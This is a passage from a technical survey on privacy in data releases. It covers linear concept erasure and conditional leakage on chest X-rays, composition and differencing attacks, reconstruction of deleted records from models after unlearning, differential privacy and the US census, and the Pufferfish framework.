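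He and colleagues measure conditional leakage by giving the attacker W and then comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis alone doesn't raise this *conditional AUROC*, so a representation that adds no information to the diagnosis scores 0.5.

### Why one eraser cannot meet both targets

LEACE provides *global* linear guardedness, meaning that the mean representation is the same for everyone with the concept Z as for everyone without it. Preventing someone who knows W from recovering Z requires a different guarantee, that the two means agree within each value of W. He et al. prove that if W and Z are associated, no representation can satisfy both conditions and still let a linear reader predict W from a difference in means.

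The proof splits the covariance between X′ and Z into a part within each value of W and a part that runs through W:

Cov(X′, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of inputs with W = 1. For the inputs where W = w, c_w is the covariance between X′ and Z, μ_w is the mean of X′, and ρ_w is the share with Z = 1. Global guardedness makes the left side zero. But the last term is nonzero when X′ keeps a linear task signal (so μ₁ ≠ μ₀) and the task is associated with the concept (so ρ₁ ≠ ρ₀). The terms in c₀ and c₁ must then cancel it, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero. Global erasure therefore offsets the effect of the association between W and Z by leaving an opposite association between X′ and Z within at least one of the two groups.

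Suppose X consists of just two numbers, W and Z. With the frequencies from the X-rays, the covariance of X with Z is proportional to (0.77, 1). After an eraser deletes that direction, each coordinate of X′ is a multiple of W − 0.77Z, plus a constant.

| Patient | W − 0.77Z |
|---|---|
| Neither pneumothorax nor tube | 0 |
| Tube only | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax only | 1 |
| Both | 0.23 |

The number averages 0.11 both for patients with a tube and for patients without one, so it linearly guards Z. But a linear reader given the diagnosis can subtract the number from W and get 0.77Z, which reveals every tube. A nonlinear reader doesn't need the diagnosis, because all four values are different.

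The erasure also made the scores worse at detecting pneumothorax. Treated patients, who have both a pneumothorax and a tube, now score only slightly above healthy ones. The eraser lowered their scores so that they would no longer reflect that people with tubes are usually ill, even though any recipient who knows the diagnosis could have worked that out.

A perfect nonlinear eraser has the same conflict. If X′ gave no information about Z beyond what W gives, its distribution among patients with a tube would be a mixture of 88% its distribution for pneumothorax and 12% its distribution for no pneumothorax. Among patients without a tube, the proportions would be 11% and 89%. For X′ to be independent of Z, these mixtures must be identical, which is possible only if X′ has the same distribution with and without pneumothorax. X′ would then contain no information about the diagnosis. So if W and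 Z are associated, any useful representation that is independent of Z has conditional leakage.

The problem can remain even when W and Z are unrelated, as the exclusive-or example shows. LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued concept. If the concept lies along different directions for patients with and without the diagnosis, a linear signal remains in at least one of the groups.

### Erasing within each value of the task

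He and colleagues therefore change the eraser's goal. Their method, *TC-LEACE* (task-conditional LEACE), computes the difference in mean representation between patients with and without a tube for each of the two diagnoses. It then whitens the representations, deletes both directions and unwhitens, as LEACE does with one direction. Fitting it requires examples labelled with both W and Z, but the same formula then applies to every image without labels. The erasers of Eid and colleagues instead use a separate formula for each task label and have to predict the label first.

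In the two-number example, patients with the same diagnosis differ only in the second number, so TC-LEACE deletes that direction and leaves only W in X′. A recipient can then predict the diagnosis perfectly but learns nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis implies. TC-LEACE gives up global guardedness by design, since a linear predictor that isn't given W can still use the association between diagnosis and tube to predict tubes from X′.

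He and colleagues used representations from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays from other sources. They kept each patient's images together when splitting the data, and fitted the erasers and attackers on different patients. Each attack used either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. The table gives AUROCs on new patients.

| What the reader predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
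|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, given the diagnosis and comparing only patients who share it | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Diagnosis, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the release passes both of the usual audits, but its conditional AUROC is still 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), well above the 0.578 that chance could explain. In the first audit, a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as it must. In the second, the attack on X′ alone scores 0.804, below the imputation ceiling of 0.886, which makes the representation seem to reveal less about tubes than the diagnosis does.

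The second audit misses this because it mostly compares patients with different diagnoses. If you pick one patient with a tube and one without, they share a diagnosis only about 20% of the time. LEACE made the attack worse at ranking the other 80% of pairs, which lowered the overall score, but much of the leakage within each diagnosis remained.

LEACE also made the diagnosis much harder for a linear probe to predict, lowering its AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. As in the two-number example, the drop was largest for treated patients. Before erasure, the probe ranked a treated pneumothorax above an image with neither condition about 95% of the time. After erasure, it did so about 61% of the time, compared with 81% for an untreated pneumothorax. The neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021 because it could still use nonlinear traces of the diagnosis.

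He and colleagues derive a formula that uses only the unedited representations to estimate the part of the linear loss that comes from comparing patients with different tube status. The formula predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. A hospital could therefore roughly estimate this loss before erasing anything.

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, with nearly the same conditional leakage as LEACE. It also did better when the probe had to separate untreated pneumothorax from images with neither condition (0.854 against 0.808). These images contain no tubes, so the probe using tubes as a shortcut to the diagnosis can't explain this result, though it could explain part of the overall gain. Two other image models gave similar results.

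LEACE would nonetheless look better in an ordinary audit, because the attack on the representation alone scores 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE. Nearly all of that difference comes from imputation. A hospital that chose LEACE on this evidence would lose much of the linear task signal to hide something that can already be inferred from the diagnosis.

TC-LEACE does little to stop the leakage. A conditional AUROC of 0.767 means a determined recipient can still infer treatment history, because the method's guarantee, like LEACE's, covers only linear readers on the fitting data. Even against logistic regression, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE on new patients. In a follow-up, He and colleagues added the released images to the data used to fit the eraser. Logistic regression then scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.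 This suggests that TC-LEACE's linear leakage on new patients comes from fitting the eraser on too little data, whereas some of LEACE's would remain however much data was used.

### Two other erasers

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which seems at first to avoid the problem because it erases the concept Z while protecting the task. The edited representation X′ has zero covariance with Z and the same covariance with the task variable W as the original X. Among all linear edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes X the least.

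But the proof above applies directly to SPLINCE. SPLINCE keeps the linear task signal by preserving the covariance with W. If W and Z are associated, it must therefore leave covariance with Z within at least one value of W.

It doesn't help a recipient who retrains a linear classifier, either. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two erasers delete the same direction, classifiers retrained without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions after either one. In the two-number example, LEACE and SPLINCE both reduce X to the number W − 0.77Z and differ only in how they spread it over the two coordinates. A retrained classifier can undo that difference by adjusting its weights. On the X-rays, retrained linear classifiers scored within 0.003 of each other after the two methods, or within 0.009 when the fitting data included the released images.

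SPLINCE is useful when the classifier stays fixed, because the classifier's weights were trained with the task information in its original place. This is usually the case inside a language model, where retraining the last layer often takes too much compute.

Another proposed defense for medical images increased the leakage. It estimates how the mean representation changes with the sensitive attribute and subtracts that change from each image, using the image's own label for that attribute. On the X-rays, the neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for another medical model, BiomedCLIP. This can happen even when X contains only the diagnosis W and nothing else about tubes. If the mean of X is 0.77 higher for people with tubes, the defense subtracts 0.77 from each of their representations. The released value, W − 0.77Z, then includes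 the tube label Z directly, which X did not.

### How far the X-ray result extends

The proof holds for any task and concept that are associated, but the measurements come from one pair of labels at one hospital. Only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax, about 34 in each test set. This left He and colleagues with too few validation examples to choose the attacker by its conditional score, so they used its overall score. They had also looked at these X-rays before fixing their hypotheses, but had not looked at most of the celebrity photographs. In the celebrity photographs, most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, and the advantage of TC-LEACE was too small to pass the planned statistical test. The case for TC-LEACE is therefore strongest when the concept is strongly associated with the task.

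TC-LEACE protects against recipients whose side information is W, so it also relies on an assumption about what recipients know, and that kind of assumption undermined k-anonymity. Suppose a recipient instead knows whether the patient was in intensive care (V), and X′ contains the exclusive-or of V and Z. If V is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the diagnosis and the tube, X′ can pass every test within each diagnosis and still reveal the tube to anyone who knows V.

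An eraser could add V to the facts it conditions on, but each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of groups. Ten such facts make 1,024 groups, each with its own difference in means to estimate. With the X-rays, there were only two groups, and one was already too small for a good estimate.

Accounting for more outside facts is easier in an audit than in erasure. An auditor can give one reader X′ and everything a recipient might plausibly know, then compare its score with that of a reader given only the same facts. A higher score with X′ is evidence of conditional leakage. For these audits, He and colleagues recommend nonlinear readers and separate scores for each group. For what the audit can't cover, they suggest restricting access and having recipients sign data use agreements. Sweeney likewise recommended policies and contracts for cases where the data holder had misjudged what recipients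 knew.

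## Checking what several releases reveal together

Some of a recipient's side information may come from the data custodian's own earlier or later releases about the same people. *Reconstruction Attacks* (Wu, 2021), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of an employer who can ask a health insurer how many employees have a certain illness. The insurer withholds small counts. The employer asks how many of the people who joined the company before a certain date have the illness, and the answer is 417. For people who joined before the following day, the answer is 418. If only one person joined on that date, the employer knows that this person is ill.

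This is a *differencing attack*, which Diffix used noise to prevent. Withholding small counts doesn't stop it, because both counts are large. If the insurer publishes a running total, an attacker doesn't have to think of the right questions, since any two successive totals can differ by one person.

### Tables that were anonymised separately

*Composition* is the way leakage adds up over several releases, which need not come from the same organisation. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which two hospitals in one city each publish a k-anonymous table of patients. Alice's employer knows her age and ZIP code, and that she recently visited both hospitals. Alice matches four records in one table, which list AIDS, heart disease and viral infections, and six in the other, which list AIDS, tuberculosis,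 flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both lists, so the employer learns her diagnosis, even though each table met its hospital's standard for k-anonymity.

To measure how often this happens, Ganta and colleagues took two census datasets and drew two samples from each, with 5,000 people in common. They anonymised the samples separately, with occupation as the secret, and looked for occupations that appeared in both of a person's groups. With k = 5, only one occupation was left for about 12% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 60% in the second. At most four were left for more than 60% in the first and about 95% in the second. The first dataset had only 14 possible occupations and the second had 247, so two groups in the second were less likely to share a wrong one.

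Stricter versions of k-anonymity also require the secrets within each group to vary, or to resemble those in the whole table. These versions weakened the attack but did not stop it, because two varied lists may still share only one entry. They also made the data much less useful. In one setting, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under one rule and 1,300 under the other.

The attack assumes that the attacker knows who is in both tables and can find each person's group. That isn't always possible. For one anonymisation method, a simple rule found the right group about 70% of the time.

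### Subtracting the erased vector from the original

Erasing a concept always results in two closely related versions of the same data, the original X and the erased X′. In the four-point example, X − X′ is (−1, 0) for both points with Z = 0 and (1, 0) for both points with Z = 1. Someone with both versions of this data can therefore determine Z from the difference, even though X′ alone contains no information about Z.

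Something similar holds for every eraser that achieves linear guardedness. Since the class means of X′ are equal, X − X′ must contain the whole difference between the class means of X. For a two-valued concept, the formula in *LEACE* makes every X − X′ a multiple of one fixed vector. That multiple is proportional to the prediction a linear regression of Z on X would give for the input, minus the average prediction. Someone with enough pairs of X and X′ can therefore recover these scores without any labelled examples, and only has to work out which class each end of the scale corresponds to.

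Anyone who has X and some labels could ignore X′ and train a probe on X. The practical question is therefore whether a recipient of X′ can obtain X or something equivalent. There are several ways this can happen:

- The original model is public. Anyone can download BERT, so a recipient who also has the biographies can compute X for each of them.
- The raw input is available. Even if the model is private, a recipient can look for the concept in the text or image itself, or run a different model on it.
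- The eraser is public. It can't turn X′ back into X, because it maps many different representations to the same X′. But it contains the weights of the regression, so it is a ready-made detector for anyone with unedited representations. Keeping it secret helps only a little if the model is public, since the code for LEACE is public too and a recipient with labelled examples can fit a similar eraser.
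- The recipient has two versions of X with different concepts erased. The version without age may still contain gender, and the version without gender may still contain age.

Two versions can also be a problem when the custodian erased the same concept from both. Suppose the custodian refits LEACE on a new sample, and sampling error changes the estimated concept direction in the four-point example from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), with everything else unchanged. The table gives the second coordinate of X′ under each eraser.

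| Z | X | Original eraser | Refitted eraser | Refitted minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, −1) | −1 | −0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | −1 | −1.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.88 | −0.12 |

The sign of the difference gives Z every time. More generally, each LEACE fit for a two-valued concept removes information from X only along its own estimated direction. If the two directions differ, some weighted sum of the two versions recovers X exactly, unless rounding has erased the small differences between the versions. A linear classifier given both versions can then recover the concept, even if each release is linearly guarded on its own.

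### Why deleting a record can expose it

Models change over time too, partly because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data. The cleanest response is *exact unlearning*, retraining the model without the person's record. But this creates two models whose training data differ only by that record.

An average is the simplest possible model. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 100 employees, $40,000, which reveals very little about any one of them. One employee then asks the company to remove their record, and the company publishes the average of the other 99, $39,800. Anyone who has both averages can now calculate that the employee earns 100 × 40,000 − 99 × 39,800 = $59,800. Removing the record exposed a salary that the first average alone had obscured.

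Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, found the same effect in trained classifiers. Their attack tried to determine whether a particular record had been in the training data, which is called *membership inference*. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data has a certain disease. For a decision tree that had not overfitted, an ordinary attack on the original model had an AUROC close to 0.5. An attack that used the outputs of both the original model and the one produced after deletion reached 0.89. Deletion harms privacy most in models like this one, which reveal little about their training data beforehand.

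Releasing only the model's top confidence score did not stop the attack, but releasing only the predicted label did. That defense does not help if the attacker has the model's weights.

### Recovering whole records from simple models

With the weights, an attacker can sometimes recover the entire deleted record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed this for linear regression. If β⁺ and β⁻ are the model's weights before and after the deletion of a record x, then

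C(β⁺ − β⁻) = α x

where α is a single number and C is a matrix that depends on how the features vary together in the training data. The attacker doesn't have the training data but can estimate C from public records of similar people. Linear models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, and this fixes α.

Bertran and colleagues retrained each model in full, so imperfect unlearning can't explain their results. On census income data from three states, they recovered the deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression. For logistic regression and support vector machines (another kind of linear classifier), the attack's equation holds only approximately, but many reconstructions were close. The attack also produced recognisable copies of small images from classifiers built on 4,096 fixed random features. By contrast, a leading membership attack on a single linear model did little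 better than guessing.

The attack also works on a linear model trained on top of a fixed representation, where it recovers the deleted record's representation. If the developer trained a classifier on unedited representations, an attacker can use one person's deletion request to recover their representation X, then use a probe to predict the concept Z from it.

These experiments deleted one record at a time. If a custodian deletes several at once, the calculation for linear regression gives only a weighted sum of the deleted records. Deleting in batches therefore makes this attack harder, but it has not protected language models.

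### Language models before and after deletion

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, attacked language models after exact unlearning. They fine-tuned each model on a set of texts, then fine-tuned a fresh copy without some of them. The attacker knows how each deleted text begins and wants the rest. At each step, the attack exaggerates the difference between the two models:

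score = p_new × (p_old / p_new)^w

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give a possible next token, and w is greater than 1. Suppose w = 2 and the old model gives two tokens a probability of 0.2 each. If the new model gives them 0.1 and 0.2, their scores are 0.4 and 0.2. The first token scores higher because it became less likely when the text was removed. The attack uses only tokens that have a reasonably high probability under the old model, which keeps the result readable.

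The table gives the share of deleted texts for which the attacker recovered the rest word for word.

| Texts and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Invented patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Retraining worked as intended, since the new model alone reproduces almost nothing. For Llama 2, most of the leak comes from the old model alone, but access to the new model as well increases the leak in every row. An attacker who saved the old model's output probabilities before the deletion doesn't need its weights. Adding noise during retraining weakened the attack only at levels that left the model barely better than before fine-tuning.

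Exact unlearning is too expensive for most large language models, so developers usually rely on *approximate unlearning*, which continues training the existing model to make the unwanted text less likely. *TRACE* (2026) shows that this leaves a much clearer trace. An attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning, but knows nothing about the deleted texts, can use changes in the numbers the model stores for each token to narrow down which tokens were in those texts. The attacker then assembles sequences to which the old model assigns much higher probability than the new one does.

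When eight texts were deleted at a time, the attack recovered 61% to 96% of them exactly, across six models and six unlearning methods. For Llama 2 7B and invented author biographies, it recovered at least 90% with every unlearning method, while the same search using only the old model recovered 8% to 29%. When 128 texts were deleted at once, the attack still recovered 71% to 74%. Compressing the new model to four bits per weight made no difference. Exact retraining greatly reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

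These rates depend on how well the old model had memorised the texts. For one small model, the share recovered rose from 51% after four passes through the texts to 84% after six. A text that appeared only once among trillions of training tokens would presumably be much harder to recover.

### People who never asked for deletion

A person who requests deletion can also be the attacker. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider a user who has some data removed from an image classifier, queries it before and after, and compares the results to find out whose data is still in it. In one experiment, they removed 5% of the training images. The classifier's predictions changed less for the remaining training images, which it had memorised, than for images it had never seen, so a stable prediction is evidence that an image is in the training data.

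*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends this to a three-way attack that separates deleted, retained and unseen records. It worked with five unlearning methods on six datasets. A custodian who checks only the deleted records will therefore miss part of the leak.

### From records to whole subjects

All of these attacks on models concern particular records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* separates undoing the effect of particular training examples from removing everything a model knows about a subject. Recovering the texts used for unlearning doesn't show that an attacker can recover all of the model's knowledge of a subject by comparing the old and new models. For hazardous knowledge, though, an attacker who kept the old model may not need to recover anything, because that model can still provide the knowledge.

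The difference between two releases can also reveal which subject the developer worked on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares language models with versions further trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The average change in the models' internal states pointed to the topic even on unrelated text. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Because these models had learned new material, the experiment doesn't show that removing a subject leaves an equally readable trace. A custodian should still test for one.

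### What a custodian has to list

Before claiming that a concept or record is gone, a custodian needs an inventory of everything that someone could compare with the new release:

- stored copies of X, including caches and backups, and who has access to them
- the inputs and the model that produced X, and which recipients can get both
- every eraser fitted so far, the concept it removed, and who received its output
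- every earlier version of each model, including compressed copies, and any outputs that users could have saved
- releases by other organisations about the same people.

The custodian can remove some of these risks by fitting one eraser for all the concepts and giving every recipient the same version of X′. Old models are harder to deal with because developers often keep them for audits or in case an update fails. Restricting access to them helps only if they were never public.

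No custodian can list everything that other organisations have released or will release. To check for combined leakage, each hospital in the example would have had to know what the other was going to publish. Ganta and colleagues therefore recommend methods whose guarantees hold whatever else an attacker knows, such as differential privacy. A theorem about differential privacy bounds the total leakage over several releases.

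## What differential privacy guarantees, and what it leaves learnable

The insurer's counts of 417 and 418 exposed an employee because both were exact. Adding a random error to each count would obscure the difference between them. *Differential privacy* specifies how much error is enough, no matter who reads the counts or what they compare them with. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

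Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output partly at random. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can make an output at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 0, privacy is perfect, but the output is useless because it doesn't depend on the data. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces an output, so unlike k-anonymity, it can't be checked by inspecting a published table.

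For a count, the standard procedure is the *Laplace mechanism*. It adds a random number x, drawn with density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. If the true count is c, the density of publishing y is

(ε/2) e^(−ε|y − c|)

One person's record changes c by at most 1, so it changes the distance |y − c| by at most 1 and the density by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the error is √2/ε, about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. The error has the same distribution for a block of ten people as for a whole country, so it can exceed the block's count but is negligible in the national count.

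### Three strengths

The guarantee holds however someone analyzes the output. Suppose they apply a function f to it, and T is a set of possible results. The outputs that f maps into T form a set S, and the inequality already covers every S. A neural network therefore can't extract more from the output than the bound allows, whereas it could find gender in representations where linear methods could not.

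It also holds for any side information. Suppose an attacker knows everyone's record except for one secret bit of Alice's. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × Pr[output | bit is 1] / Pr[output | bit is 0]

Side information can change an attacker's old odds, but the ratio of the new odds to the old always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and one who starts at 10% can reach at most about 23%.

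| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 50% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

The guarantee still holds when several answers are combined, but with a larger ε. If each answer has its own independent noise, the probability of a series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. The e^ε factors therefore multiply, so the ε values add up. This *basic composition theorem* holds even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, or if the answers come from organisations unaware of each other, as long as each one uses differential privacy.

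A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 thus add up to ε = 10, which formally guarantees very little protection. That total covers even the very unlikely case in which every answer points the same way. If the insurer answered one question a hundred times with fresh noise, an attacker who made the best use of the answers could tell 417 from 418 only about 69% of the time. Because the worst case is so unlikely, the *advanced composition theorem* can give a smaller bound by letting it fail with a small probability δ. With δ at one in a million, the bound for the hundred answers is about 6.3 instead of 10.

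Privacy losses accumulate across answers under composition, so a data custodian can set a total privacy budget ε, divide it among the answers and stop when it is used up. With a fixed budget, more answers require more noise in each. Under advanced composition, the noise per answer grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. With n people and n questions, the errors are therefore of order √n or slightly more, which is large enough to stop Dinur and Nissim's fast attack from working.

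### The 2020 census

In 2018, after attacking its own 2010 tables, the US Census Bureau announced that it would replace swapping with a form of differential privacy. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) describes the resulting method, the *TopDown Algorithm*, as adding noise to all the data and then running an optimization that removes the noise from certain totals, called *invariants*.

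For the tables used in redistricting, the Bureau set ε to 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, under a variant of the definition with a tiny δ. An ε of 17.14 lets the odds change by a factor of about 28 million, so it formally guarantees almost nothing against someone who knows every other record and combines all the tables. The practical protection looks much better, since the Bureau's repeat of its 2010 attack did only about as well as guessing for people who stand out from their neighbors. But this result, like a failed probe, is evidence from only one attack, and another might do better.

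The noise made figures for small places less reliable. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the census showed 14 people living in a Chicago block that is entirely a bend in the river. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues had earlier found that a test version with a smaller ε systematically undercounted racially mixed voting precincts. The Bureau raised ε before it published the final data. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), the same team found that the final method was about as accurate as swapping. Its errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but they could be substantial for areas with few people, where confidentiality is also hardest to protect.

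The invariants weaken the guarantee in a different way. The Constitution requires exact state populations, and the Bureau also chose to publish some other totals unchanged, including the number of housing units in each block. An attacker who knows everyone else the census counted in a state can use the exact state total to tell whether it counted Alice there, however small ε is.

Bailie and colleagues repair the definition by comparing only datasets with the same invariants. The guarantee can then cover which block Alice lives in or how old she is, but not whether the state's total includes her. They also specify that the guarantee protects a person's record after the Bureau has filled in missing answers. If the Bureau used one person's answers to fill in someone else's record, protecting a single record doesn't fully protect the person who answered.

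A form of swapping is also provably differentially private once invariants are taken into account. If the Census Bureau had used it in 2020, the nominal ε would have been lower, but many more totals would have been exact. A smaller ε therefore doesn't necessarily mean better protection, and anyone who quotes one should also state which statistics the publisher left exact.

### The ban on noise

According to *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), which many other researchers signed, the Census Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited "noise infusion" in every statistical product of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order's preferred method is *coarsening*, or publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges. It allows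 *suppression*, or withholding values, only as a last resort.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't go back to its 2010 method. It doesn't affect data the Bureau has already published.

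Dwork argues that coarsening can fail on both counts, leaving statistics that are less useful and still expose people. Her example has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the published totals show 40 employees in North Bend's two firms, 25 in the two bottling companies, and 45 in the two firms that are publicly owned, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler. Every total combines two firms, yet

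North Bend's brewery = (40 + 45 − 25) / 2 = 30 employees

As with the hospital, the problem is exact answers about overlapping groups. The order allows rounding, which would make this result less exact, but rounding has no comparable composition theorem. Even if the insurer had rounded its running totals to the nearest ten, they would have exposed an ill employee whose arrival took the total from 414 to 415, because the published figure would have risen from 410 to 420.

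In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), APDU, an association of data users, expects the order to result in less privacy, less usable data or both. One immediate effect came in August, when the Census Bureau (2026) left open the release date of its one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey, while it looked for a method that complied with the order.

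The ban was still in force at the end of October 2026. Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* (2026) reports that Congress could override the administration's census policies by passing a law, which the president could veto, or by attaching conditions to a spending bill. The Census Bureau plans to publish demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. Until then, nobody outside the Bureau can test how well its next method resists reconstruction.

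### Population facts stay learnable

Differential privacy guarantees less than an older standard. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can meet this standard.

Suppose someone knows only that Alice is two inches shorter than the average woman in her country. They can then work out her height from a published average, even if the data doesn't include her. The general proof uses the exclusive-or again. If a release is useful, its readers learn something they could not have predicted. Let W be one bit of this information and Z be Alice's secret. An attacker who is given the exclusive-or of W and Z can compute Z once the release reveals W. The full proof also covers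 releases that reveal W only approximately.

The same argument applies to concept erasure. If X′ helps predict a task label that the recipient couldn't already predict, there is some side information that would expose Z when combined with X′.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker took part. The definition deliberately permits this, because a study would be pointless if nobody could learn such facts from it. The protection against side information has the same limit. Someone who doesn't already know the other records may learn a lot about Alice from what the output reveals about people like her.

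Applying the definition to an erased representation requires deciding what counts as a record. If a record is one of the biographies used to fit the eraser, the guarantee hides whether that biography was in the sample, but not the gender of the next person whose X′ the recipient receives.

Alternatively, we could treat each whole representation as a one-record dataset, so that any two inputs must produce nearly the same distribution of X′. This *local* version hides gender, but it hides profession equally well, because the definition can't protect Z while leaving W readable. At ε = 1, a recipient who starts with even odds that someone is a surgeon or a nurse can't become more than 73% sure of either.

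### Why a thousand documents defeat the guarantee

For a language model, the natural record is a training document, and a dangerous fact may appear in many documents. *Group privacy* determines how much protection remains. Start with a training set that contains k documents stating the fact, and replace them one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any trained model by a factor of at most e^ε, so all k together change it by at most

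(e^ε)^k = e^(kε)

At ε = 0.1 per document, a fact found in ten documents has a guarantee of ε = 1, which is meaningful. For a fact found in 1,000 documents, the guarantee weakens to ε = 100, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 10⁴³ and so provides no protection.

A simple count shows that the weakness is real and not just the result of a loose bound. If someone publishes, with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the number of documents that state the fact, the typical error is about 14, so anyone can tell whether 1,000 documents state it or none do.

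Protecting the whole group at ε = 1 would require ε = 0.001 per document. The typical error in the count would then be about 1,400. But this would also limit what the model could learn from any other 1,000 documents, including harmless ones, because the definition of differential privacy doesn't distinguish between topics.

VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model that Google released in 2025, illustrates this limit. Google trained it with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers say that the model has essentially not learned facts that occur in only one sequence, but can generally provide information that appears in many. They also say that it is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. This kind of training therefore makes a model much less useful even when the aim is to protect individual records, and it isn't designed to remove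 widely documented knowledge.

### Protecting a property instead of a record

*Pufferfish*, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012, lets the custodian choose what to protect. The custodian lists pairs of statements that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of probability distributions that describe how the data might have arisen. For every pair s and t, every distribution θ in Θ that gives both a nonzero probability, and every set S of outputs, the mechanism must satisfy

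Pr[M(D) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | t, θ]

and the same with s and t exchanged.

This fits concept erasure much better. Let s be "Z = 1", let t be "Z = 0", and let the output be X′. If both values of Z are equally likely, no reader of any kind can guess Z from X′ with accuracy above e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If ε = 0, X′ is independent of Z. The definition limits what X′ may reveal about W only where W itself gives information about Z.

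Θ contains assumptions about the attacker, so the guarantee does not cover someone whose beliefs, including their side information, don't match any distribution in Θ. Pufferfish guarantees also don't compose in general. If W and Z are independent fair coin tosses and Θ contains only this distribution, a release of W and a release of the exclusive-or of W and Z each have ε = 0 for the secret Z. A custodian who adds the two values would get a total leakage of zero, although the two releases together reveal Z.

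*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2022) applies Pufferfish to properties of a whole dataset or of the population it came from. For example, a company might want to publish staff statistics without revealing what share of its employees are women.

Hiding such a property usually takes much more noise than hiding one person. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men have taken parental leave. If 30% of the staff are women, about 190 people have taken leave, and if 50% are women, about 250 have. Hiding which share is right means covering a difference of 60 people, which takes roughly 60 times as much noise as hiding one person. A statistic unrelated to gender would need little or no extra noise. This is an advantage over group privacy, which ignores whether a statistic is connected to the secret.

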